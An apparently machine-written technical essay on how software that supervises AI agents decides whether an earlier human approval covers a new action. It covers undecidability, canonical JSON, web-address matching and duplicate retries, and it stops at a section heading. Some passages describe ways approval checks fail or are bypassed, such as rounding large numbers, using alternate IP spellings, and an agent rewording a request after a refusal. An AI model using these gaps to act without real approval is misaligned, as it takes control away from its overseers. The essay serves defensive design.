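# Deciding when two agent actions have the same consequence

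## What it means to reuse an approval

Software that supervises AI agents reuses an approval when it lets a new action run without asking, because it treats a person's earlier approval as covering that action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model combined with ordinary software that calls and executes external tools. Microsoft defines a *tool call* as one use of a tool. An *action* is one thing an agent asks to do by calling a tool, such as one shell command (a line of text for the operating system to carry out), one database statement, or one call to an online service.

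Before taking an action that could do harm, the software usually stops and shows a *permission prompt*, which displays the action and offers at least the options yes and no. Answering yes is an approval. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an approval as an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation.

Take a developer who runs a small online shop and has a coding agent tidy up the project and bill a customer. In the course of one session the agent asks to do four things:

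- run the project's tests, with `npm test`
- clear the folder of generated files, with `find build -type f -delete`
- delete old draft orders from the database, with `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft' AND created < '2026-01-01'`
- send an invoice through a billing service, with `send_invoice(order=1042)`

The developer approves each action, and the work continues. The agent changes some code and tries to run the tests again. The build folder fills up again, and more old drafts turn up. The billing service never confirms that the invoice went out, so the agent tries to resend it. Should the software request approval every time?

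If an agent never reuses an approval, the prompts pile up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) says that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts, and Michael and Roesner point out that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. The option "don't ask again" is meant to reduce these prompts. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a prompt for `npm test` with the choice "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The star stands for any further text, so this choice also approves commands that the developer has never seen. For example, in a project that uses the Jest testing tool, `npm test -- --updateSnapshot` overwrites the stored results that the tests check against.

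*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the person wants the same decision made for them in future. Someone who has approved twenty invoices may have read each one and may want to read the next one too.

### Consequence, coverage and the two errors

What an action does depends on more than its text. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "test", so the same command can do something different after the agent edits that file. *State* is everything outside the action's text that affects what it does, including files, database rows, settings, the current folder, and the time. The *consequence* of an action a from a state s, written C(a, s), is the set of changes and disclosures the action causes when it runs from that state.

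Two actions a and b are *equivalent* if C(a, s) = C(b, s) for every state s under consideration.

Reusing an approval requires more than equivalence. Equivalence compares two actions from the same state, whereas reuse involves both the state in which the person approved and the state in which the new action would run. Suppose the `DELETE` statement removed 40 abandoned drafts when the developer approved it. A colleague then imports 3,000 old orders from a previous shop system and marks them as drafts until someone has checked them. The agent proposes the identical statement. It is equivalent to the approved one, since every action is equivalent to itself, but it would now delete 3,000 orders that the developer did not know about when approving it.

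So we need a further definition that refers to the approval. Let A be the changes and disclosures that the earlier approval allowed. A new action b, about to run from state t, is *covered* if C(b, t) ⊆ A, meaning that it causes only changes and disclosures the approval allowed. An action can be covered without being equivalent to the approved one. The reverse is also possible, as the imported orders show.

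It is hard to find out what A contains. The developer saw a line of database code and clicked yes, but it is unclear from the click whether it allowed the removal of only those 40 rows or of any old draft whenever one appears. Zhou and Zhang set a similar condition for permission systems in general, that the controls must let through only effects that the approved policy permits. They treat writing down correctly what the user permits and enforcing what has been written down as separate obligations, and software can meet the second perfectly while enforcing the wrong A.

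A *matching rule* is the procedure that decides whether an earlier approval applies to a new action. It can cause *wrongful reuse*, where an action runs on an approval that does not cover it, or a *needless prompt*, where the user is asked again about an action that an earlier approval covers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a similar pair of errors in software that labels tools by their consequences: labeling a dangerous tool harmless may let it bypass the rule meant to stop it, while labeling a harmless tool dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt or a blocked action.

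A matching rule is *sound* if it never causes wrongful reuse, however many needless prompts it produces. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that prompts for every action is sound even though it never reuses an approval. Soundness also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If the developer knowingly approves the deletion of the wrong folder, the resulting disaster is not wrongful reuse.

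With these definitions in place, "the same" still leaves four things open.

### Which effects count

The developer has approved `find build -type f -delete`, and the agent now proposes `rm -rf build`. Both commands delete the generated files, but the new one also removes the folders, which the approved one leaves empty. They have the same consequence only if ordinary files are all that count. A build tool that needs the folder to exist will fail after the new command.

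If every effect counts as part of an action's consequence, practically no two actions will have the same consequence, and the software will ask for approval every time. Even two runs of the same tests take slightly different times and write different timestamps to a log.

The designers of the web had to settle a version of this question. MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains that the HTTP specification (the rules by which browsers and servers exchange requests) compares repeated requests by their intended effect on the server. The server may log the time of each request, and a repeated deletion may return "not found" where the original returned "success". These differences don't matter under the specification, but either could matter to someone else, such as an auditor who reads the logs.

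Counting too few effects is the more dangerous mistake, and disclosure is the easiest effect to leave out, because sending a customer list to a stranger can leave every file unchanged. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and the arguments it accepts stay the same. Comparing local files before and after would show no difference. Even running time can matter, because it costs money when the tests run on rented machines.

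Existing vocabularies differ on which actions count as the same. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it modifies its environment, whether the modification is destructive, whether a repeat call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. A tool's supplier can set these hints falsely. Yan uses categories meant for people without a software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Clearing the build folder and deleting draft orders both count as deletion under Yan's scheme, although the developer can regenerate the build folder in a minute and can't recover the orders without a backup. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* considered whether they could reverse an action as well as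 what type of action it was.

Choosing which effects count means removing some items from C(a, s) and C(b, s) before comparing what remains. Every matching rule based on effects does this, even if its designer hasn't thought about it.

### From the present state or from every state

Suppose the agent deletes the old drafts with a statement that lists their 40 order numbers instead of selecting them by date. Before the colleague's import, this statement has exactly the same consequence as the approved one. After the import, the approved statement would also delete the 3,000 new rows, while the statement with the list would not.

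A command's effect can also depend on the folder it runs in. `find build -type f -delete` and `find /home/ana/shop/build -type f -delete` do the same thing while the agent is working in the shop's folder, but different things once it has moved elsewhere. Anthropic's documentation describes a less visible case, in which running git, a program that tracks versions of code, in a new folder can set off scripts stored with that folder. A harmless-looking command can then do whatever those scripts do.

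A middle position is to require that the two actions have the same consequence from every state that can actually arise. If the database accepts only "draft" and "paid" as an order's status, and never a blank, then `status = 'draft'` and `status <> 'paid'` always pick out the same orders. This is no longer guaranteed once somebody adds the status "refunded".

How strict the test for reusing an approval must be depends on how long the approval is meant to last. For a single immediate run, it is enough that the two actions have the same consequence from the current state, provided that nothing changes between the check and the run. A standing "don't ask again" will apply in states that nobody has seen yet, so the actions must have the same consequence from all of those states, and no program can decide that for every pair of actions.

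### Matching the approved action or staying within it

Now the agent asks to delete only one customer's old drafts, which would remove 3 of the 40 rows. The new statement is not equivalent to the approved one. But if the approval set an upper limit, it covers the new statement, and asking again looks pointless. Zhou and Zhang similarly argue that, in a task with several steps, multiple tool calls may carry out one decision that the user has already approved, and a further call within the scope of that decision need not require a new approval.

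However, a command with fewer effects than the approved one can still fall outside the approval. Suppose the developer had approved a single command that copied the orders table to a backup and then deleted the drafts. A later command that only deletes the drafts has no new effects, so it stays within the approval if each effect is checked separately. But the developer agreed to a deletion with a backup, which the later command doesn't make. In such cases, A must include conditions on the order and combination of effects, not just a list of permitted ones. Zhou and Zhang handle this by comparing whole execution histories when a policy concerns the order of events or a running total.

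A developer who refuses to let an agent delete 40 orders has presumably also refused to let it delete 400, whereas permission to delete 40 does not justify deleting 400. People also expect a refusal to apply when the request is worded differently. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several requests, watched the agent carry on by another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

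### Whether a second time counts as the same

An agent called `send_invoice(order=1042)`, received no response from the billing service, and is about to make the call again. The request is identical to the one the developer approved, but if the first call went through, the customer will receive two invoices.

Clearing the build folder twice in a row is harmless, since nothing is left to delete the second time. Such an action is *idempotent*, meaning that running it again straight away leaves things as a single run left them. Write s·a for the state after action a has run from state s. Then a is idempotent if (s·a)·a = s·a for every s, considering only the effects that count. MDN's examples are a request to delete a particular item, which is idempotent, and a request to add a row to a table, which is not, since sending it three times adds three rows. The repeat has to come straight away because,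 if the build folder has filled up in the meantime, clearing it again deletes new files.

The function C already handles repeats. Once the invoice has gone out, the state is different, and the consequence of making the call from that state is a second invoice. But C cannot determine whether the developer allowed one invoice or as many as the agent chooses to send. Zhou and Zhang discuss the same problem with a purchase. After a timeout, the original order may already have gone through, so a retry could buy a second item. The agent might also hand the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one item, and together they would buy two without either exceeding its limit.

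Engineers usually attach a fixed identifier to the request so that the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. This works less well for agents than for ordinary programs. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, changing the arguments or switching to another tool. If it emails the invoice as an attachment instead, the customer still gets the invoice twice, even though the two actions share almost no wording.

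### Six views of when an approval applies

The main approaches to building a matching rule differ in what they compare:

- **Exact request:** an approval applies only to the very request that the person saw, with the same text and the same arguments.
- **Normalised text:** the software first rewrites actions into a standard form, so that trivial differences in wording disappear, and then compares the results with what the person approved.
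- **Proof:** the software reuses an approval only once it has proved that the new action and the approved one are equivalent from every state under consideration.
- **Observed effects:** the software runs the new action where it can still discard the results, records what changed between the state before and the state after (an *effect diff*), and compares that record with the approved one.
- **Granted boundary:** the person approves limits, such as a folder, a recipient or a sum of money, and any action that stays inside them runs without a prompt.
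- **A model's judgement:** a language model reads the earlier approval and the new action and judges whether the one applies to the other.

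## Why no program can decide sameness in every case

No program can determine, for every pair of actions, whether the two are equivalent. This limits what sounds like the safest of the six views, which requires proving equivalence before reusing an approval. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some program answers it correctly in finite time for every case, and *undecidable* otherwise. Equivalence is undecidable when actions can run ordinary programs, and the proof needs only two short scripts (files of commands).

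### Two scripts and the halting problem

Suppose the developer has approved `plain.sh`, which deletes an old export called `drafts.csv`. The agent now proposes `late.sh`, which runs a program P and then deletes the same file. P can calculate, use memory and repeat steps, but it can't access files, databases or the network.

If P eventually stops, `late.sh` then deletes the file, so it has the same consequence as `plain.sh`, provided that running time doesn't count as an effect. If P runs forever, `late.sh` never deletes the file. So the two scripts have the same consequence exactly when P stops.

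Suppose a program could always tell whether two scripts are equivalent. We could then find out whether any program P stops by putting P into `late.sh` and comparing the result with `plain.sh`. But deciding whether an arbitrary program stops is the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of Turing's proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program p stops on input x. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. G loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H returns that G stops, and stops if H returns that G doesn't. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

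The comparison can be hard even when P is easy to understand. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. With this search as P, `late.sh` is equivalent to `plain.sh` exactly when the conjecture is false, so deciding whether the two scripts are equivalent would settle a problem that is still open.

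### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved a much more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

The proof uses the same trick as `late.sh`. Suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Some other program q has the property. Build a program that runs P silently and then behaves like q. This program has the property if P stops, and otherwise it does nothing forever and lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem. In `late.sh`, q is `plain.sh` and the property is "has the same consequence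 as `plain.sh`".

Rice's version covers the results that programs compute, but an agent's script can delete a file without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for programs judged by the sequence of actions they perform. The same construction works because the new program performs no action while P is running.

The problem is no easier when the approved action is simple and fixed. `plain.sh` contains a single deletion, and all the difficulty comes from the new script. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that "behaves like p" is undecidable for every program p, however simple.

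A program can easily check properties of a script's text, such as whether it contains the letters `rm`, but this isn't enough to determine what the script will do.

### No perfect normal form

Ideally, a rule that compares normalised text would use a perfect normal form, which gives two actions the same form exactly when they are equivalent. No program can compute one. If a program could, comparing the normalised forms of `late.sh` and `plain.sh` letter by letter would show whether they are equivalent.

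A perfect normal form exists as a mathematical object. The normal form of a script is the shortest script with the same consequence from every state, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. But no program can compute the normal form of every script.

Any normalisation that software can run therefore gives different forms to some equivalent actions, gives the same form to some actions that are not equivalent, or both. If a system reuses an approval whenever two forms match, the first fault causes needless prompts and the second can cause the system to reuse an approval wrongly.

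### Infinitely many needless prompts

Suppose the approval of `plain.sh` allows the deletion of `drafts.csv` and nothing else. Reusing it for `late.sh` would do no harm, since `late.sh` either deletes that file or does nothing. The script `extra.sh` is more dangerous. It deletes `drafts.csv`, runs P, and then deletes the customer list, `customers.csv`. If P runs forever, `extra.sh` is equivalent to `plain.sh` and the approval covers it. If P stops, `extra.sh` also deletes `customers.csv`, which the developer never approved.

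A sound matching rule that always returns either "reuse" or "ask" must return "ask" for `extra.sh` whenever P stops. If it returned "ask" for only finitely many programs P that run forever, a programmer could list them in a table and make the rule return "reuse" for each. The patched rule would then return "reuse" exactly when P runs forever, which would solve the halting problem. So the original rule must prompt needlessly for infinitely many equivalent pairs.

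If the list of misses were finite, a program containing the correct list would exist, even if nobody knew what was on it. Turing proved that no such program exists, so the list must be infinite. Amer and colleagues apply the same argument to filters on language model output. If no program can decide which outputs are forbidden, and the model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

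One can even construct a missed case for any given rule. Suppose a script deletes `drafts.csv`, applies the matching rule to its own text, and deletes `customers.csv` only if the rule returns "reuse". A sound rule has to return "ask", because returning "reuse" would cause the script to delete the customer list. When the rule returns "ask", the script leaves that list alone, so the approval already covered the script and the prompt was unnecessary. Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind against four sound safety checkers. None of the checkers certified the program written against it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. Each program was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

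### Testing can prove a difference but not equality

The scripts so far were hard to compare because they might never finish. If two scripts always finish, a single input on which they do different things proves they are not equivalent. A program that tries one input after another will eventually find such an input if there is one. If there is none, and there are infinitely many possible inputs, the search never ends.

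An example adapted from Franco and Gershenson shows why a long run of successful tests proves little. Two scripts each take a number x. The first deletes order x. The second runs program P for x steps, deletes order x, and also deletes order x + 1 if P has stopped by then. Both scripts always finish. If P stops after exactly a million steps, the scripts agree for every x below a million and differ for every x from a million up. If P never stops, they agree for every x. A tester who has tried every number up to 999,999 cannot tell these two cases apart.

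Pérez-Acle tested a program that searches for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The violation appeared at step 1,001, so a test that stopped after 1,000 steps would have missed it. The same kind of test on the Goldbach program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no counterexample, but the conjecture remains open.

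A proof can show that two programs agree on every input, even when there are too many inputs to test. For example, algebra shows that x + x and 2x are equal for every number. But Franco and Gershenson prove that any method that never wrongly certifies a program as equivalent to a given program will miss some programs that are equivalent. Rice had already shown that this limit remains even if we consider only programs that always finish.

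### Running both actions from a known state

All these results rule out a single method that works for every pair. They don't show that any particular pair is impossible to decide, and Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions."

If the question is only whether two actions have the same consequence from the present state within a minute, the software can run both. It makes two copies of the state, runs the approved action in one and the new action in the other, stops each after a minute, and compares the results. This settles the question for that state and time limit, as long as the copies can reproduce everything the actions depend on.

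Franco and Gershenson prove that a program can always decide whether two programs give the same results within a fixed number of steps. Under this limit, a slow copy of a program, which idles past the limit and then does the same work, counts as different from the original. Two programs that are both still running at the limit count as the same, whatever they would do next. The second case is dangerous if the software then runs the new action for longer than the trial, so the real run needs the same limit.

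No checker can get the answer faster in every case by reading the script instead of running it. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict arrives before the time limit, the program still has time to make it wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the one that ran the program for the full limit was right about the programs written to defeat it.

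Real computers also have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A program that returns to an earlier state of the whole machine will repeat itself forever, so one only has to run it until it halts or repeats a state. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits.

### Languages in which equivalence is decidable

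The other way out is to limit what actions can express. Each of the following restrictions makes equivalence decidable, at very different costs.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. An automaton can represent the permitted stages of an invoice (draft, sent, paid) by accepting some sequences of events and rejecting others. A program can compare two automata by feeding both the same symbols and recording every pair of states they can reach together. The automata differ if one ever accepts where the other rejects. If they have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the search always ends. An algorithm published by John Hopcroft and Richard Karp in 1971 takes time almost proportional to m + n if each state and symbol determine a single next state.

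*Loop-free code over finite values* always finishes and has finitely many inputs, so testing every input decides whether two programs are equivalent. But a single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Methods such as symbolic execution handle many inputs at once and are often far faster, but the problem is coNP-complete. It is easy to check that two programs differ on a given input, but every known general method can take exponential time to find such an input in the worst case.

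*Kleene algebra with tests* keeps loops but ignores what the individual actions do. It treats "upload" or "clear the build folder" as bare symbols and reasons only about their order, repetition and the yes-or-no conditions that control them. It can prove, for instance, that these two programs are equivalent:

- if the tests passed, upload and then clear the folder; otherwise, report and then clear the folder
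- if the tests passed, upload; otherwise, report; then, in either case, clear the folder

Smolka, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests*, show that a proof of equivalence holds whatever the actions mean. A failure to prove equivalence is less informative. For example, clearing the folder twice counts as different from clearing it once, because the algebra doesn't include the fact that the second clearing changes nothing.

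Equivalence in the full algebra is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows moderately with the size of the programs, but every known method can take exponential time. Smolka and colleagues restrict the algebra to ordinary "if" and "while" statements, which makes the time nearly linear as long as the set of conditions is fixed. The time grows quickly as conditions are added, because 20 conditions already have over a million combinations of yes and no. In *Outrunning Big KATs* (2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues avoid listing the combinations by describing groups of them with logical formulas. Their method scales to programs with thousands of conditions and actions, and it exposed a bug in Ghidra, a widely used tool that turns machine code back into readable code.

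Very little extra knowledge can make equivalence undecidable again. For example, an agent might set a price to 10, double the price, and clear the build folder. Clearing the folder can swap places with either price action without changing the outcome, but the two price actions can't swap with each other. In *Kleene Algebra with Transitive Commutativity Conditions*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that when Kleene algebra includes facts of this kind, equivalence is decidable exactly when "can swap with" is transitive, meaning that if a can swap with b and b can swap with c, then a can swap with c. The three actions above break that condition, so no program can decide equivalence for every program built from them with choice and repetition. Equivalence of statements in full SQL, the usual database language, is also undecidable.

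A restriction has to limit what actions can compute, not only how they are written. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent that may call Python can pass it any program as data. Even a fixed command such as `npm test` can start an arbitrary program.

### Is the problem therefore hopeless?

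*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that Rice's theorem rules out a whole approach to governing AI agents, which is to give an agent unrestricted use of a general-purpose programming language and then try to govern the agent by analysing its programs.

The argument shows that no rule can avoid both wrongful reuse and needless prompts for every script. But a matching rule doesn't have to sort every pair correctly, because it can return "ask", which leaves the decision to a person without asserting that the two actions differ. Pérez-Acle states that a checker needs a list it can check, containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and that it doesn't matter which other programs are on the list. Linux already works this way for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. Its verifier admits only extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some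 that are safe.

The shop's list of cases that must go through without a prompt could be quite short. It might contain repeat runs of the tests with the same code and settings, and repeat clearing of the build folder. A program can recognise these cases without solving the halting problem.

Needless prompts can be infinite in number and still be rare. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a sound filter that blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes the permitted items on a long enough list of common outputs and blocks everything else, though somebody still has to establish which items are permitted. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those that could be classified performed the forbidden operation, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of them. The hard cases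 seem to be ones that somebody has to construct on purpose, although random programs are a poor model of an agent's commands and an even poorer one of commands that an attacker has influenced.

If the rule is sound, an attacker can at most use such a script to trigger another prompt. But extra prompts accumulate, and if there are so many that the developer stops reading them, the rule loses most of the benefit of being sound.

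The developer can't solve the halting problem either, but doesn't need to in order to answer the prompt. If `extra.sh` searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before deleting `customers.csv`, the developer can't know whether the script will ever reach the deletion. The developer can still refuse, ask for a version without the search, or decide that losing the file would be acceptable. In that last case, the new approval allows the deletion whether or not it ever happens.

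## First view: an approval covers only the exact request shown

The simplest matching rule reuses an approval only when the agent proposes exactly the request the person approved, with the same tool and the same arguments. A program can always check this because it only has to compare the text of the two requests character by character, whatever they would do when run.

The argument for this rule is that approving `send_invoice(order=1042)` shows only that the developer accepts that invoice. Any looser rule relies on a guess about what else the developer would accept, and if the guess is wrong, the agent does something that nobody agreed to. A developer who wants to give wider permission can do so explicitly. The rule is also easy to audit, because every action that ran has an approval with the same text.

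GitLab, which hosts software projects, chose this rule for the riskier tools of its coding agent, Duo. *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* describes a design in which approving `npm install` covers only that exact command and lasts for the session. Approvals for tools that write, edit or delete files work the same way. For tools that GitLab considers safe, such as those that search or read files, one approval covers every later use. A developer who lets the agent read the project's introduction therefore also lets it read the file containing the billing service's password.

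Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar choice in Microsoft's code editor. By default, the developer approves a terminal command once. The developer can also approve the exact command, or every command that starts with the same words, for one session or permanently.

### Matching structured requests

A call to a service often travels as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Suppose the billing tool also takes an amount and a recipient, and the developer approves this call:

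`{"order": 1042, "amount": 5.0, "to": "mia@client.example"}`

Later the agent produces this one:

`{"to":"mia@client.example","amount":5,"order":1042}`

The texts differ, but they ask for the same thing. A program can recognise this in four steps:

1. **Serialise:** write the call out as JSON text, including the name of the tool.
2. **Canonicalise:** rewrite the text in a single standard form.
3. **Hash:** compute a short fingerprint of the result. The widely used SHA-256 function gives a fingerprint of 64 characters, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one.
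4. **Compare:** look for the fingerprint among those of the approved calls.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a standard form for the second step. Their scheme removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one fixed way, so that 5.0 becomes 5. Leaving out the tool's name, both calls above turn into the same text:

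`{"amount":5,"order":1042,"to":"mia@client.example"}`

If the agent changes the recipient to `mia@cl1ent.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter i, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software asks for approval again.

The scheme doesn't remove every harmless difference between requests. It keeps the order of a list, so listing the same two attachments in reverse order causes a prompt. It doesn't fill in default values, so adding `"currency":"EUR"` causes a prompt even if the service would have assumed euros. A program can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and the scheme treats the two as different even though they look identical on screen.

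Large numbers can cause the more serious error. The scheme treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can represent every whole number only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. A typical JSON reader rounds the next whole number, 9,007,199,254,740,993, down to that value. An approval to delete record 9007199254740992 would then have the same fingerprint as a request to delete record 9007199254740993. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to send such numbers as text in quotation marks, and a matching rule that ignores this requirement can wrongly reuse an approval.

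A call with two `to` fields is also dangerous because some programs use the first and others the last. The prompt could show one recipient while the billing service writes to the other. The scheme forbids repeated field names partly for this reason. A more general protection is to display, hash and send the same canonical text, which works because canonical JSON is still valid JSON.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, build a whole protocol around exact approval. The agent never holds the key to the billing service. A separate program, the custodian, keeps the key and makes the calls. The agent proposes an operation in a standard form that states:

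- what to do, to which target and within what limits
- who may carry it out and who may receive any secret it releases
- when the approval expires and how many times the custodian may use it

The user's own device displays this description. The user signs the description's fingerprint, together with a one-time token, using a passkey (a signing key that stays inside the device). The custodian recomputes the fingerprint from the description it received and checks the signature. If the agent has changed the recipient in the meantime, the check fails.

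Yu and colleagues prove that the custodian will not carry out an operation that differs in meaning from the signed one. The proof assumes, besides standard cryptography, that the description includes every field that matters to the authority being used, that the device displays all of it, and that the agent can't add anything relevant afterwards. They also warn that the protection fails if the standard form is ambiguous, however strong the hash function is. In their test, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that took 0.45 milliseconds without it. The test used a software imitation of the passkey and excluded the time a person needs to read and decide, which is probably far longer. They leave measuring that time in realistic work to future research.

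### Matching web addresses

Web addresses also come in several spellings. Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, arranges the ways of comparing them as a ladder. Each rung recognises more addresses as equivalent and takes more work:

- **Identical characters:** the two addresses match exactly.
- **General syntax:** capital letters don't matter in the part before the first slash of the path, `%63` is another way to write the letter c, and a step into a folder cancels a step back out. `HTTP://Shop.example/a/../orders` therefore becomes `http://shop.example/orders`.
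- **Rules for one type of address:** ordinary web addresses that start with `http` use port 80 unless they name another, so `http://shop.example` and `http://shop.example:80/` are equivalent.
- **Observed behaviour:** if the server redirects `/data` to `/data/`, a program that collects web pages may treat the two as equivalent from then on.

Berners-Lee says that methods for comparing addresses should "minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives". A false positive treats two addresses as equivalent when they lead to different things, so an approval could be reused for an action it didn't cover. A false negative misses a real match and causes an unnecessary approval prompt. No method can avoid every false negative, because the owner of two domain names may serve the same page from both, and the addresses wouldn't show it.

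For approvals, it seems wise not to treat two addresses as the same just because one redirects to the other. Whoever runs the server can change the redirect after the developer has approved an address.

Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, explains why this preference suits permissions. When a match grants access, a false positive lets someone do something forbidden, whereas a false negative at worst blocks something permitted. When a match denies access, the false negative is the dangerous error. Exact matching is therefore a cautious choice for remembered approvals but a risky one for a list of forbidden addresses. If the list contains `http://10.0.1.2`, an agent can often reach the same machine by writing `http://10.0.258`, which many programs read as the same address.

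Even a careful comparison can fail if two programs use different rules to compare names. In one of Thaler's examples, a company pays for its employees' accounts with an online service. Chuck, a malicious employee, asks for an account named `alice#stuff`. The company's software treats this as a new name and issues Chuck a pass for it. But the service ignores everything after the `#`, so the pass opens Alice's account. An agent could similarly use an approval for one address to act on another if the program that checks approvals and the tool that acts on them read addresses differently.

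When an agent fetches web pages in Visual Studio Code, approving `https://example.com` covers every page at that address, but not `http://example.com` or `https://sub.example.com`. This avoids many prompts for pages on the same site, but it also lets the agent send a customer's details to that host in the address of a later request without another prompt.

### Sending the same request twice

Suppose the developer approves a payment of €50 to a freelancer, and the shop's balance falls from €400 to €350. If the agent sends the same request again, the balance falls to €300 and the freelancer has received €100. If the developer allowed only one payment, the second is a wrongful reuse of the approval, even though the text of the two requests is identical.

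Each HTTP request names a *method*, the type of operation it asks for. Some methods are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating an identical request should have the same effect on the server as sending it once. A *safe* method only asks to read. MDN lists all safe methods as idempotent, along with PUT, which stores an item at a given address, and DELETE. POST, the usual method for creating an order or a payment, isn't guaranteed to be idempotent, and neither is PATCH, which changes part of an item.

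ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* reports the retry rule in the HTTP specification, RFC 9110. A program should not automatically retry a request that isn't idempotent unless it can determine that a repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. A proxy, which passes requests along for others, must never automatically retry such a request.

The method is only a coarse guide to what a request does. Programs often use POST for long search queries that change nothing, and a matching rule that looks only at the method has to treat these like payments. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) proposes a separate method for such requests, which software could repeat automatically. But a method doesn't guarantee what the service will do, and a careless developer can make a reading request delete something. A "safe" method is also one that isn't meant to change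 anything, but it can still disclose information. For example, a request to read `https://stats.example/?email=mia@client.example` gives Mia's email address to whoever runs that site.

For payments, engineers attach a unique identifier, called an *idempotency key*, to the request. The service records the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the recorded result instead of paying twice. With approvals, the supervising software should create the key when the developer approves and use it for every attempt. If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, the service will pay each time. The request's fingerprint can't replace the key, because if the developer wanted to pay the same freelancer another €50 next month, that request would have the same fingerprint and the service would ignore it as a repeat.

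Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which a helper must reserve an item before buying it, so that two helpers don't each buy the single item a user approved. Checking what remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step; otherwise, both helpers could check before either has reserved.

If the purchase then times out, nobody knows whether the item is still available under the limit. Releasing the reservation could allow a second purchase, while keeping it forever could block useful work. Zhou and Zhang propose keeping the request on record as unresolved until the service confirms what happened. Withdrawing the approval in the meantime prevents a retry but doesn't cancel a request that has already reached the service.

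These methods work as long as the software can recognise a retry. An agent that makes a new plan after a timeout may split an order for two items into two orders, or buy from a different shop. The new request then has a different fingerprint and gets a new key. Exact matching at least prompts the developer again, which looser rules might not. But the prompt looks like one for a new purchase, so the developer can easily approve a duplicate by mistake unless it also shows that an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

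### When the agent words the request differently

The obvious objection to exact matching is that agents don't repeat themselves exactly. After running `npm test`, the agent may propose `npm test --silent`, `cd shop && npm test`, or a version that shows only the last twenty lines. Each has its own fingerprint. Canonical JSON doesn't help, because the whole command is a single string in one field. The problem is worse with email, because the model may write a slightly different message every time.

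The first version of GitLab Duo's approvals compared fingerprints, so any slight difference caused a new prompt. GitLab later added approvals with wildcards, which can cover all `npm` commands for a session. These avoid the repeated prompts by giving up exact matching for those commands.

Yu and colleagues reduce the number of prompts while keeping the rule by letting the user sign an ordered list of operations at once. If the agent has twelve invoices to send, the user can read twelve lines and approve them together, but each call must still match its own line. This suits work the agent can plan in advance. It is much less useful in debugging, where the next command depends on what the last one printed.

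Another way is to give the agent narrower tools. If the developer adds a tool called `run_tests` that takes no arguments, the agent has nothing to reword. But somebody has to write a tool for each routine task, and the agent will still need the general command line for everything else.

### When the same words do something new

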